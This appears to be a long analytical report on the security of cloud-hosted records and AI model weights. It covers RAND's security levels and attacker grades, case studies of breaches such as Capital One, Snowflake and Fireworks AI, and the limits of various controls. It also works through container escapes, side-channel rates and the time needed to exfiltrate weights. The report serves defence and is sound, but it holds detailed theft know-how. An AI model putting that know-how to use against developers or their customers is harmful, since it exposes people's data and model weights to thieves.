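| Level | Main measures added |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Storage mainly in cloud providers' data centres; basic encryption; access logs; a second proof of identity at login |
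| SL2 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; encryption keys in a key management system; physical security keys for staff; external security reviews |
| SL3 | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy; approval by several people for sensitive access; an insider-threat programme; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing; isolated storage; four independent layers |
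| SL5 | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters; mathematical checks of key hardware designs; eight independent layers |

A major cloud provider gives its customers much of the physical security needed at the lower levels, since using a standard provider satisfies the SL2 requirement for guarded data centres. At SL3, someone also has to search the premises for unauthorised devices, and at SL4, critical protections have to be built into hardware. A customer can't inspect the provider's buildings or modify its servers, so it has to persuade the provider to do the work or move elsewhere.

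SL3 also starts to restrict the developer's own staff. Some experts wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access to the weights, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Better interfaces make such limits more practical, because a researcher who can run experiments through a restricted program does not need the weights file. Because the layers of defense are independent, a state that finds a zero-day in one still has to get through the others.

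Confidential computing first appears in the benchmark at SL4, but the experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the next strategic step, and Nevo and colleagues list it among the urgent priorities for developers at any level. However, they did not consider it ready for production use in mid-2024.

The SL5 benchmark requires the same level of protection as top-secret government information. Security takes priority over keeping the service running, so engineers cannot connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to diagnose a critical fault. Executives and others who handle sensitive material get personal protection.

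Even so, the benchmark makes an exception for weights in production use, because a model that answers customers over the internet cannot sit on a completely isolated network. RAND recommends developing hardware that would run a model without releasing its weights, much as existing devices use an encryption key without revealing it. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve and suggested that the missing measures might take about five years. A draft standard for SL5 followed in 2026.

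### Problems with a single scale

The OC3 grade would cover both a clerk at an AI company who accepts $500 to copy a file she can already open and ten skilled hackers with $1 million who fail to get past the login page. Nevo and colleagues justify this by arguing that robust defence against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. The scale therefore ranks attackers at this grade by how much it costs to defend against them, and at the other grades mainly by what they can do.

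The grades are also meant to be cumulative, so that an OC4 operation has every capacity of an OC3 one. In practice, though, a foreign intelligence service starts without the clerk's access and must recruit her or place someone like her. Separate measures of resources and initial access would describe both attackers better, but would be harder for a company or regulator to turn into a single target.

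Threats against people also fit the lower grades badly. RAND points out that even minor criminals can find out where someone lives and threaten to stab them, yet it gives extortion a score of 1 for both OC1 and OC2. This may be partly because a threat counts as a success only if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, and few people at an AI company have useful access.

An attacker's capacity does not establish its intent. A state that can spend $1 billion on a theft will not spend it to steal from a village clinic. Grading operations rather than attackers partly addresses this, because an operation's budget reflects how much the attacker wants the file, but the defender has to guess that budget in advance. The feasibility scores also combine capacity and intent, since the experts had to consider whether an attacker would be both able and willing to use a method. Military takeover scores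 1 at OC4, presumably because few states would send soldiers into a data centre for a routine job.

A cloud provider does not fit properly on the scale. Its staff run the hypervisor and have keys to the building, so it could take a tenant's file without $1 million or ten hackers. The OC3 definition covers insiders "within the organization", which for a developer most naturally means its own employees. The framework treats suppliers as a route for other attackers, with a score of 3 at OC4, but omits suppliers that steal the data themselves. A tenant's insider-threat programme has no authority over a rogue technician at the provider, even if the tenant classes that technician as an OC3 insider.

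The scores are also judgements from 2024, and the researchers marked seven vectors as likely to change very rapidly, including social engineering and all five AI-specific attacks. One of the five is distillation, which they count as a way of stealing weights because it mimics the weights. They gave an OC3 attacker a 20–40% chance of success with it, an estimate that now looks low if Anthropic's 2026 accusations against three Chinese developers are right.

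AI tools may have made other scores too low. Finding a single zero-day scored 1 for OC1, but Thiergart reported in 2025 that someone had used o3, an OpenAI model, to find one in the Linux kernel. The experts also had reason to suspect underestimates, since many of those from national security said the public never hears of the vast majority of major state attacks.

### Three thieves who want records

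RAND designed the framework for the weights of frontier models. Three record thieves show how much of it carries over.

The first is a hospital clerk who takes a bribe to look up a celebrity's file. As an insider she is OC3, so the hospital would need SL3. Automatic alerts for unusual access would help to catch her. But the hospital can't limit access to records to a few dozen people, require several signatures before a doctor opens a chart in an emergency, or hide the contents from staff behind an interface. Its most useful defences are to give the clerk access only to patients she deals with and to check the logs for any misuse this doesn't prevent. The logs may get her dismissed, but they can't undo the disclosure. Both principles, minimal permissions and access logs, already appear at SL1.

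An extortion gang that attacks hundreds of hospitals with the same tools is easier to grade. The gang may have OC3 resources, but at an illustrative $3,000 per hospital, each attack is OC2. SL2 suits this threat well. Its examples include installing security updates within seven days on staff devices and within 21 days on production systems, which would fix many of the vulnerabilities such a gang exploits. However, the scores apply to one attack on one victim. With a 20% chance at each of 100 hospitals, the gang would expect to break into about 20, exposing patients across the country even if each hospital thought its own odds acceptable. If the gang decides that one hospital is worth months of work, it becomes an OC3 threat to that hospital.

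The last thief is an intelligence service that wants one diplomat's psychiatric history. Its routine operations rank as OC4, which suggests SL4 protection, but the service may not need OC4 methods. RAND cites a breach of the US government's personnel office in which a group based in China used a credential stolen from a subcontractor to reach tens of millions of background-check forms. Exposed credentials give even an amateur a 40–60% chance of progress, so a defender who prepared only for sophisticated attacks would be unprepared for this simpler one.

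SL4's main additions would do little to protect the diplomat's psychiatric file. Confidential computing doesn't stop someone who logs in with a valid password, and output limits fail because the file is so small. If the weights take up one terabyte and the file one megabyte, a limit that made stealing the weights take a year would let the file out in about 32 seconds.

RAND's researchers faced a similar problem when they turned from weights to the methods behind them, which leak more easily. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five grades of attacker but wrote five new defence levels. They also added six attack vectors, including reading over someone's shoulder and learning secrets from former employees. Their central principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that each person sees only what their work requires.

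Hospitals could likewise keep the OC grades and choose defences to suit records. A cap on how many charts each employee can open would be more practical than the strictest of the new rules, which include living quarters on site and a ban on remote work. The cap would not stop the clerk, who needs only one chart, but it would slow bulk copying. At 100 charts a day, a doctor could probably work normally, while someone using her password would need about 27 years to copy a million charts.

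## Stolen credentials, misconfigured accounts and disloyal staff

A customer's files can be stolen even when the cloud provider's security works as intended, because the customer decides which accounts may open them. In most of the thefts below, the provider's systems answered a valid request.

### Three routes on the customer's side

A credential is anything that proves an identity to a computer. People mostly use passwords, while programs use API keys and tokens, which are strings of characters that work for whoever presents them. In credential theft, an outsider obtains a credential and the system treats them as the credential's owner. A misconfiguration is a setting that allows more than the customer intended, such as a storage folder open to the whole internet. An insider is someone who abuses access that the customer deliberately gave them.

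Tricking an employee into giving away a password is credential theft, since a better login system would prevent it, though companies sometimes call the employee an "insider threat". The same system would not stop a clerk who sells files, because she logs in as herself. Misconfigurations also differ from software flaws, because a customer can correct its own settings in minutes, but only the software's maker can repair a flaw.

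Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* counts 1,969 breaches in American public filings for the first half of the year. It attributes 58% to hacking, 5% to accidental disclosure and 1% to insiders. The filings did not reveal the cause of another 34%. The insider share is probably too low, because in many states a clerk who looks up one neighbour's file affects too few people to trigger a report.

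The table lists the main thefts of records covered in this section.

| Theft | What the thieves took | Demand | Known cost | Main missing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital One, 2019 | Data on about 106 million people, mostly credit card applicants | None | $80 million fine, $190 million settlement | Narrow permissions for a firewall |
| Snowflake customers, 2024 | Data from up to 165 organisations, including AT&T | AT&T reportedly paid about $370,000 | $28 million settlement by AT&T | Second proof of identity at login |
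| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Salesforce data from more than 700 organisations | Ransom, which Salesforce refused | No public total | Short-lived, narrow tokens |
| Coinbase, 2025 | Details of 69,461 customers | $20 million, refused | $180–400 million, by Coinbase's estimate | Limits on what support agents could open |
| Canvas, 2026 | Details of 275 million users, by the thieves' count | Undisclosed sum, paid | No public total | Probably separation of free accounts from schools' data |
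| Uber, through Fireworks AI, 2026 | Licence details of 149,346 people | None reported | No public total | Limits on what a supplier's credentials could copy |

### Capital One's firewall

Capital One, an American bank, kept credit card applications in Amazon's S3 storage. It also ran a firewall, a program that filters web traffic, on a rented Amazon machine. In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a software engineer, found that a wrong setting let outsiders pass requests through the firewall to addresses inside the bank's cloud. One of these addresses belonged to Amazon's metadata service, which gives each machine temporary credentials for its own account.

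According to the FBI's complaint, one command obtained the credentials of the firewall's account, a second listed the bank's storage folders, and a third copied their contents. The account could list more than 700 folders. A firewall has no obvious need to read credit card applications, and if the bank had denied the account permission to read them, Thompson could not have copied them even with working credentials.

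Encryption didn't protect the files, because the storage service decrypted them for the firewall's account. But Capital One had also tokenised most Social Security numbers, replacing them with meaningless substitutes and keeping the real numbers elsewhere. Thompson got about 140,000 Social Security numbers, although the files covered some 100 million Americans.

Thompson had worked for Amazon until 2016, but she was not an insider, since she used no access from her old job. According to prosecutors, she had built a tool to search for AWS customers whose accounts had similar faults, and took data from more than 30 organisations. Capital One's logs recorded the copying, but the bank learned of it only in July, about four months later, when a stranger emailed.

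Under shared responsibility, both wrong settings were the bank's fault. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren argued that Amazon shared the blame, because it knew about this kind of attack and competitors already blocked the simplest version. In November 2019 Amazon released a metadata service that was harder to exploit, though existing customers had to switch to it themselves. A provider can therefore meet its formal duties and still choose defaults that make its customers' mistakes more dangerous.

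More recent misconfigurations have been simpler. SquareML, an analytics supplier, left an active database key on a public website for about 14 months, according to the data security company PKWARE. The database held lab results for members of a Denver health plan. Publishing the key was a misconfiguration, but anyone who copied it could log in with a valid credential, so the case overlaps with credential theft. At DigiCert, which issues the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, a server migration left customers' passports and driving licences accessible online, according to Bright Defense's *List of Recent Data Breaches in 2026*.

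### Snowflake's customers and their old passwords

Snowflake sells a database service that runs on all three major clouds. In 2024 criminals logged in to its customers' accounts with passwords collected by infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved logins from a computer. Mandiant investigated, traced every case it handled to a customer's stolen credentials, and found no evidence of a break-in at Snowflake.

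Some of the passwords had been stolen in 2020 and still worked. The affected accounts did not require a second proof of identity and accepted logins from any network address. Some infected computers belonged to contractors, who also used them for games and pirated software. A contractor may have logins for several clients, so one infected laptop can expose all of those clients.

Thieves copied AT&T's records of calls and texts made by nearly all its mobile customers during six months of 2022. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, but not what anyone said. *Wired* reported that AT&T paid the thieves about $370,000 to delete their copy. An intelligence service could use such records to find out whom an official or a journalist talks to, though a fraudster could do little with them.

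Snowflake had left each user to decide whether to turn on multi-factor authentication. It did not let a customer's administrators require it for all users until July 2024, after the thefts. It later made that requirement the default for new accounts.

Outsiders can struggle to tell whether data was taken with stolen passwords or through a flaw in the provider's systems. ITPro's *Hacker claims to have stolen millions of Azure customer records* covers a seller who offered about 3.6 million records, which he said he had copied from companies' Azure accounts with compromised credentials. Researchers at HudsonRock, a security company, thought infostealer malware was the most likely explanation, because a flaw in Azure would have affected far more victims. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since someone who found such a flaw might use it sparingly to avoid discovery. TCS, one of the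 alleged victims, disputed the breach, saying the information appeared to be more than four years old.

### Suppliers with keys to other companies' data

Companies often let a supplier's program into their cloud accounts, usually through OAuth, which gives the program a token so that it never needs the customer's password. The token represents a login that has already taken place, so a thief who presents it doesn't have to prove his identity.

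Drift, a website chatbot owned by the software company Salesloft, stored tokens that gave access to its customers' accounts at Salesforce, where companies keep their sales and support records. Intruders got into Salesloft's code repository between March and June 2025, and then into Drift's AWS account, where they found the tokens. Over ten days in August, they used the tokens to export data from more than 700 organisations.

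*Hacks, thefts and disruption*, a review of the year's breaches, puts the total from the breaches at Salesloft and Gainsight, another supplier to Salesforce customers, at one billion records or more. The affected companies included Google, Cloudflare and Verizon. Each record is a database entry, so the number of people affected could be much smaller.

The thieves searched the exported data for more credentials. Customers often paste passwords and keys into support messages, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen material. UpGuard, a security company, therefore advises against storing secrets in free-text customer records. A company that follows this advice still loses the stolen records, but the thief can't use them to get into its other systems.

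A supplier's code can be as dangerous as its tokens. LiteLLM is a free program that lets a company use many AI models through one interface. 24 Kanal's *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць* describes how a group called TeamPCP tampered with the security scanner Trivy in March 2026. LiteLLM's automated system downloaded the altered scanner without checking that it was genuine. The scanner then gained administrator rights and installed software that stole cloud keys and AI access keys.

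Analysts linked the stolen credentials to more than 2,500 organisations. Mercor, an AI start-up, told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. 24 Kanal reported that some of the stolen keys still worked nearly five months later, although victims had publicly claimed to have replaced them all. A company that had carefully reviewed LiteLLM could still have missed the danger, because it came from one of LiteLLM's own suppliers.

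Employees can also bring in outside suppliers on their own. The Record's *Cloud platform Vercel says company breached through third-party AI tool* traces a 2026 break-in at Vercel, a cloud platform for software developers, to a tool on one employee's device. According to The Stack, someone tried to sell the stolen data for $2 million, and investigators suspected that infostealer malware had taken credentials from the tool's maker, Context.ai, in February.

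### The Canvas thefts

The largest reported theft of cloud records in 2026 affected Canvas, a teaching platform that Instructure sells to schools and universities. CyberInsider's *Instructure confirms Canvas user data exposed in cyberattack* links the break-in to a flaw in the support ticket system for Free-For-Teacher accounts. According to Instructure's *Incident Fact Sheet*, the intruder used one of these accounts for both the theft, which Instructure detected on April 29, and a second attack on May 7.

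The theft doesn't fit neatly into any of the three routes. The intruder used a kind of account that Instructure offered for free, so he may not have needed to steal a credential. The flaw was in Instructure's software, but the damage depended on how much an account outside any school could reach. Instructure is the schools' provider but is itself a customer of the data centre's owner, and the fault was in the customer's part of the system.

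The second attack took no more data, and Instructure stopped it after about ten minutes, but the intruder had already altered Canvas login pages. *Hacked, leaked, and held for ransom* (2026) reports that the gang, ShinyHunters, returned because Instructure had not paid, and that the disruption fell during final exams. Instructure then paid, against the FBI's advice. The loss of service may therefore have put more pressure on Instructure to pay than the stolen data did.

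Nobody outside the gang has verified its figure of 275 million people. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found only about 18,400 people in the filings that gave a confirmed count. The gang's figure is about nine times the current number of Canvas users, which is more than 30 million. Former students and duplicate accounts might explain part of the difference. Instructure said the stolen data included email addresses, course enrolments and messages, but no passwords or dates of birth.

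### Fireworks AI and its customers' weights

Fireworks AI runs open models for more than 10,000 customers and helps companies such as Uber train their own versions, so it holds customers' records as well as weights they have paid to customise. Intruders accessed both in October 2026.

On October 6, Fireworks noticed that someone was misusing its internal credentials. It notified customers between October 7 and 9, according to ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach*. Infobae's *Uber avisó a casi 150.000 conductores que hackers robaron datos* (2026) reports that the intruder reached Uber's data on October 7. Uber did not hear from Fireworks, its supplier, until October 9. An immediate warning might have prevented the theft, since Fireworks had discovered the intrusion the day before.

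Uber had set up a cloud storage area for the supplier's work and put images of driving licences in it, along with the names, addresses and licence numbers extracted from them. Uber's alerts were on but did not go off, because the thief used valid credentials and channels open to the supplier. The stolen credentials did not give access to Uber's other systems, so the separate storage area limited the damage.

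Cursor, which makes a code editor, had given Fireworks a key to a read-only storage area. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reconstructs what followed:

1. The attacker used the key to copy logs of customers' sessions with AI coding agents, mostly from 2025.
2. Some logs contained passwords or keys, which opened other services that Cursor used.
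3. On October 29 the attacker used another stolen credential to put a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours.

Up to 5,000 users received the tampered extension, which tried to give the attacker lasting access to their computers. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports that programming errors would have prevented this on many Windows and Mac machines. Cursor had already cancelled the Fireworks key, but cancelling one key does not invalidate others the thief found with it.

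Fireworks suffered its second breach through one of its suppliers. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that on October 23 criminals attacked a third-party cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines. The next day they used the provider to reach those machines and run a program there. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites an unnamed person who said the breach included tens of thousands of files, some with customer data.

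A hack of Fireworks AI exposed transcripts of users' conversations with the AI in Notion's note-taking software. Fireworks contacted Notion on November 2, when the developers believed that the incident involved only synthetic test data, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*. Four days later, Fireworks warned that real records might have leaked. Most transcripts did not include names, but they contained whatever users had typed, so anyone who pasted in a password may have exposed it.

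Several sources say that the attackers reached customers' weights in the first breach. Fireworks initially reported no evidence of access to customers' models, as TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* notes, but later acknowledged that the breach affected "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. ITPro quotes the company's phrase "incomplete model weights and datasets". Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* lists weights among the data compromised in the first breach without calling them incomplete. For the second breach, Greig mentions datasets and other AI-related data.

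"Incomplete" could mean a half-trained model, a partial copy of a finished one, or a small file of changes to an open model. The last would be the most useful to a thief. None of these reports names a customer whose weights leaked or describes anyone running the leaked weights.

The breach is still the closest known case to a confirmed theft of weights by outsiders, though it involved customised open models rather than a frontier developer's own. Fireworks believes the thieves were after AI access to resell through LLMjacking, so they may not have wanted the weights. Frontier weights could also leak incidentally if a developer kept them where a thief was looking for API keys. OffSeq's *Many Forbes AI 50 Companies Leak Secrets on GitHub* describes research by the security company Wiz, which found that many leading AI companies had accidentally published keys and warned that these could expose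 private models.

### Bribed support agents and a Google engineer

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, used overseas contractors to answer customers' questions. Criminals bribed some of these contractors to copy customers' names, addresses, identity documents and partial account numbers. The criminals then pretended to be Coinbase staff and persuaded customers to hand over cryptocurrency. In May 2025, the criminals demanded $20 million from Coinbase, which refused and offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to their arrest.

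The agents did not work directly for Coinbase, but they were customer-side insiders because Coinbase had arranged their access. Coinbase could not simply remove that access because they needed customers' details to do their jobs. A lawsuit alleges that one agent at TaskUs, a contractor, photographed as many as 200 customer records a day with her phone. At that rate, one person would have needed 347 working days to copy the records of all 69,461 victims. If the allegation is right, other agents must have been involved or someone found a faster way to copy.

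Between May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took more than 1,000 files describing the company's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. According to the indictment, he pasted text from internal files into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. He was also negotiating to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up, and later founded another. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets.

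Ding stole the kind of knowledge that RAND treats as a separate asset from model weights, which prosecutors did not accuse him of taking. Even small pieces of such knowledge can be useful, much as parts of a patient's record can be.

Neither of these methods would work for weights. Suppose an insider photographed a screen that showed 2,500 bytes at a time. Copying one terabyte would take 400 million photographs, or nearly 5,500 years at 200 a day. A thief would have to send the file over a network or carry it out on a storage device, and the developer can restrict both. Ding's case is therefore good evidence that AI companies have disloyal employees, but weaker evidence that they could easily take the weights.

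### Which controls stop which thefts

A control can stop one route and have no effect on another. The table also compares how well each one suits records and weights.

| Control | What it prevents | What it misses | Records or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login | Use of stolen passwords | Stolen tokens, insiders | Suits staff who handle either |
| Short-lived credentials | Use of old keys and tokens | A thief who acts quickly | Suits both |
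| Least privilege (the minimum access a job needs) | Misconfigured permissions; limits damage from other routes | Abuse within the job | Much stronger for weights |
| Multiparty approval | Theft by one insider or with one stolen login | Collusion, automated access | Impractical for most records, suits weights |
| Access logs | Long-running theft, if someone reads them | Theft that resembles normal work | Unusual copying is easier to spot with weights |
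| Vendor review | Some careless suppliers | A supplier's unknown weaknesses | Needed wherever a supplier holds either |

Phishing-resistant login usually relies on a physical security key or a passkey stored on a device. The device responds only to the genuine website, so a fake login page captures nothing an attacker can use elsewhere. This would have stopped the Snowflake thefts. But *Hacked, leaked, and held for ransom* describes how ShinyHunters often telephones employees, and its members impersonate IT support well. If a caller persuades an employee to approve a malicious program, the caller gets an access token for that program, however secure the login was.

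Short-lived credentials would have been most effective against the LiteLLM thieves, who had some keys that worked for months. Such credentials would have been less reliable at Uber, where the theft took place within about a day of Fireworks first noticing the intruder. A one-hour token might have expired before the theft, but an intruder who controls the machine that requests new tokens can keep renewing them.

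Least privilege works much better for weights, which almost nobody needs to copy, than for records, which support agents and nurses have to read. Coinbase could have let agents open a customer's account only while that customer was on the line, which would have slowed bulk copying but not stopped it.

Multiparty approval is practical only for rare actions. If 2,000 hospital employees each open 50 charts a day, approving every one would take 100,000 signatures daily, and staff would soon sign without looking. An AI developer might move a full copy of its weights to a new location 20 times a week, which is few enough to examine each request. If one employee in 1,000 would help a thief, the chance that two randomly chosen employees would both help is about one in a million. In practice, requiring two people to agree helps less than that, because colleagues trust each other and a thief can choose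 whom to ask.

Logs are also easier to interpret for weights than for records. A doctor who opens 40 charts may have had a busy day, but an employee who downloads a terabyte of weights to an unfamiliar machine should be asked why. Access to records requires subtler tests, such as whether the employee has any connection with the patient. The alerts at Uber show how such tests can fail when a company treats everything a supplier does with a valid credential as normal.

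Vendor review usually begins with what suppliers say about themselves. Fireworks AI's *Data Security* promises least privilege and real-time detection of suspicious activity. Cybernews reports that the company removed unnecessary elevated privileges after the breaches, so it had evidently not applied least privilege everywhere. A customer learns more by listing what each supplier's credentials can open, and can then delete whatever the supplier no longer needs. If Cursor had deleted its 2025 session logs, the stolen key would have given access to much less data.

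For an AI developer, the hardest access to restrict is that of the programs that serve a model to customers. These programs have to load the whole weights file whenever a new machine starts, often without anyone present to approve it. Someone who steals such a program's credential gets the permission that the developer has denied to its staff. The developer can accept the credential only from listed machines and require two people to change the list. But a service that adds and removes machines every hour needs software to manage the list, and an intruder who controls that software can add their own machine.

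## Other customers on the same machines

A co-tenant attacker is a paying cloud customer who tries to cross the boundary between his own programs and those of another customer on the same computer. He can try this without the victim's passwords, since he opens an account like anyone else and the provider runs his code. Researchers quoted in SC Media's *Public clouds threatened by old vulnerabilities* describe the providers' business as "remote code execution as a service", a play on the usual name for a very serious security flaw.

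Unlike an insider, a co-tenant has no authorized access to the victim's files, and unlike a credential thief, he doesn't need to pose as the victim. But he usually can't choose his neighbours. Suppose a hospital's programs run on 10 of a region's 100,000 machines. A spy who rented 1,000 virtual machines in random places would have about a 10% chance of sharing a machine with the hospital at least once. This is less of an obstacle for a gang that will take anyone's files, because it can start with whichever neighbours it gets.

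### What separates one customer from another

| Boundary | What customers share | What a failure can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | The physical computer and its hypervisor | Memory of other virtual machines on that computer |
| Container | The same, plus the operating system | Files and programs of every container on that machine |
| Partitioned GPU | One chip | Clues about a neighbour's work, or data left in memory |
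| Managed service | The provider's own programs and sometimes its keys | Potentially every customer's data |

A container packages a program with the files it needs and runs it apart from other programs, but on the same operating system. A virtual machine has its own operating system. Containers start faster and use less memory than virtual machines, but they share much more software in which an attacker can look for flaws.

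Some GPUs can be divided into partitions, which still share a few circuits. In a managed service, the boundary between customers is mostly the provider's code, which checks whose data each request may access. One mistake in that code can affect customers on thousands of machines.

### Escaping from a container

Containers reach GPUs through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which runs with high privileges on the host machine. In 2024 the security company Wiz found a flaw in the toolkit that let a malicious container read the host's files and take over the machine. Several cloud providers were vulnerable, and at some an attacker could have taken over a whole cluster shared by multiple customers. The flaw also affected gVisor, Google's hardened system for isolating containers.

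NVIDIA's first patch could be bypassed, which a later version fixed. In May 2025 Wiz reported another flaw in the same toolkit, and NVIDIA disclosed and fixed it that July. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, a malicious customer on shared GPUs could have stolen the data and models of every other customer on the machine. There is little evidence about whether anyone exploited either flaw. Vulcan Cyber, a security vendor, listed "no current evidence" of exploitation for the first, and Wiz reports none for the second.

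A thief who controls the host can copy whole files at the machine's normal speed, so this attack works for weights as well as records. Smaller models that companies run on shared GPU services are most at risk. Frontier models are less exposed because, as Jain and colleagues point out, serving a large model usually takes up entire machines.

### One database service, two failures

Cosmos DB is a Microsoft database service that many companies use. In August 2021 Wiz's researchers reported a flaw, later called ChaosDB, in its data-exploration feature. The flaw could give one customer another's primary key, which allows read and write access to the account. Microsoft's *Update on vulnerability in the Azure Cosmos DB Jupyter Notebook feature* (2021) states that only customers using the feature were affected, though CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2021-045* (2021) notes that the feature was on by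 default. Microsoft switched it off, found no sign that anyone but the researchers had gained access, and told customers whose keys might have leaked to replace them.

Four years later Wiz found a worse flaw in the same service. Wiz's *CosmosEscape* describes a single key that could fetch the primary key of any Cosmos DB account. An attacker could have looked up a particular organisation's databases and opened them, even those cut off from the public internet. The attacker would not have had to rely on being placed on the same machine as the target. Microsoft's own products, such as Teams and Copilot, also store data in Cosmos DB.

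Microsoft blocked the way in within two days of Wiz's report in November 2025, but did not finish removing the key until July 2026. It reviewed its access logs and again found only the researchers' activity. Outsiders can't check this, but using such a key should at least leave entries in a log. Strong passwords and narrow permissions would not have made a hospital any less exposed, since it still relied on Microsoft's key.

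### A malicious model among the victim's own

*ModeLeak* describes two flaws that Palo Alto Networks researchers found in Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and running models. A training job ran under an account that could read all the storage folders and data tables in the customer's project, far more than the job needed. A model with malicious code hidden in it could also copy the project's other models once someone deployed it, including adapters, the small files that fine-tuning produces, even though Google's console did not let users export them.

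The researchers planted the malicious model in their own test project, so they copied only their own files, not another customer's. Google has fixed both flaws, and Palo Alto Networks reports no abuse.

This attacker does not fit the definition of a co-tenant very well. He puts the model in a public collection and waits for a customer to download it, so the attack is closer to the tampered LiteLLM software than to an attack from another customer on the same machine. Renting a private machine would not help, because the customer would install the attacker's code on it. Customers have to check where their models come from and run untrusted ones in a separate project.

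### How much a side channel can carry

A side channel reveals data through a side effect of computing, such as how long an operation takes. Processors save time by predicting what a program will do next and working ahead. When a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces remain in the cache, a small, fast memory. Another customer on the same machine can sometimes work out secret data from those traces by timing their own operations.

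In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues used this kind of attack from a rented virtual machine on Google Cloud to obtain the private TLS key of a web server in another virtual machine, which took 15 hours on average. The attack relied partly on a processor flaw discovered in January 2018, which providers believed they had dealt with. On AWS, the attack exposed only harmless data about the host, because Amazon's hypervisor blocks its own access to customers' memory.

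The researchers attacked only their own machines, with both companies' permission. Both companies installed a patch, and Google added another layer of isolation. Google also paid the researchers a $151,515 reward, according to SecurityWeek. Neither company's monitoring detected the attack, so the lack of known abuse is weak evidence that nobody else has tried it.

Customers were less strongly separated at Cloudflare Workers, which runs customers' small web programs. To start these programs quickly, Cloudflare puts thousands of customers inside one running program. Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, extracted a login token at up to 12 bits per second from a neighbouring program they had set up themselves. Cloudflare, which employs two of the five researchers, found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness. It then improved its detection and used a processor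 feature to lock each customer's memory separately.

VMScape, an attack from ETH Zurich, affects virtual machines on many AMD and some Intel processors. SC Media reports that it leaks 32 bytes per second, enough to expose a disk encryption key in about two minutes. For GPUs, *PAGE404* (2026) reports a covert channel that carries 8,100 bits per second between separate partitions of one chip. This channel needs a program on the victim's side that deliberately sends the data, so a thief would need to have one there already. Without such a program, the researchers could tell which kind of program a neighbour was running and roughly how much text its language model had processed, but they did not recover any weights.

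The table applies these rates to a typical encryption key, the one-megabyte patient file used earlier, and one terabyte of weights.

| Channel | Rate | 256-bit key | Patient file | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare Workers | 12 bits/s | 21 seconds | 7.7 days | 21,000 years |
| VMScape | 32 bytes/s | 1 second | 8.7 hours | 990 years |
| *PAGE404*, with an accomplice | 8,100 bits/s | 0.03 seconds | 16 minutes | 31 years |

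These times cover only the copying. The attacker also has to find the secret in memory, which is why VMScape takes up to 13 minutes from start to finish and the attack on Google took hours.

At VMScape's rate, a thief who stole a different part of the weights from each of 1,000 copies at once would cut the time from 990 years to about one. But he would have to stay on the same machines as all 1,000 copies for that year, and large models rarely share a machine with other customers. Stealing a million of these patient files would take as long as stealing the weights from one copy, since the files also add up to a terabyte, but a thief could feasibly steal a single diplomat's file.

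Keys are the better target, though their usefulness to a thief varies a lot. A disk key is useless without access to the disk. A web server's TLS key lets a thief impersonate the server, but only if he can also divert its visitors. The credential that a serving program uses to fetch weights would be far more valuable, because a thief could use it to download the whole file at network speed. If that credential expired after an hour, it would probably be useless by the end of a 15-hour attack but still valid after a 13-minute one.

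RAND's score of 1 for side channels at OC3 now looks too low for stealing keys, because a university team carried out the attack in *Rain* with ordinary customer accounts and no inside information. The score still looks right for copying weights directly.

### Dedicated machines, stronger isolation and patches

A customer can pay for a dedicated host, a physical computer reserved for them alone. Hertogh and colleagues ran their tests on dedicated hosts, and both providers confirmed that these use the same hardware and software as shared machines. A dedicated host therefore has the same flaws, but no other customer can run code on it to exploit them.

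The extra cost of renting a whole machine depends on how much of it the customer needs. A hospital whose charting program would fill an eighth of a computer has to rent the other seven-eighths as well. A frontier AI developer already fills its machines, so it pays little extra to keep other customers off them. Renting whole machines doesn't protect either customer's data in a shared service such as Cosmos DB.

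Stronger isolation makes machines slower. Fully blocking the 2018 processor flaw in software would require turning off a hardware feature that virtual machines depend on for performance. Providers instead clear the cache at certain moments and prevent customers who don't trust each other from sharing a processor core. *Rain* got past both measures. Wiz concludes that containers are "not a strong security barrier" and recommends adding at least one strong barrier, such as a virtual machine. A provider that follows this advice gives up some of the savings that made containers attractive.

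Patches usually slow machines only slightly. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* says the VMScape fix typically reduces performance by about 1%, and Red Hat's *CVE-2025-40300* notes that programs which often switch in and out of the hypervisor's software slow down the most. It can be hard to tell whether a patch has worked. NVIDIA needed a second attempt at a fix, and *Rain* showed that a flaw the industry had stopped worrying about could be exploited again when combined with code that seemed harmless on its own.

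### Scrambling the weights in GPU memory

CloakLM, the defence by Jain and colleagues, deals with attackers who read a GPU's memory, or the traffic to it, from outside the developer's software. These attacks are much faster than side channels. In one test, copying a 48-gigabyte model took about 45 seconds, a rate some 30 million times VMScape's. At that speed, copying a terabyte would take about 16 minutes.

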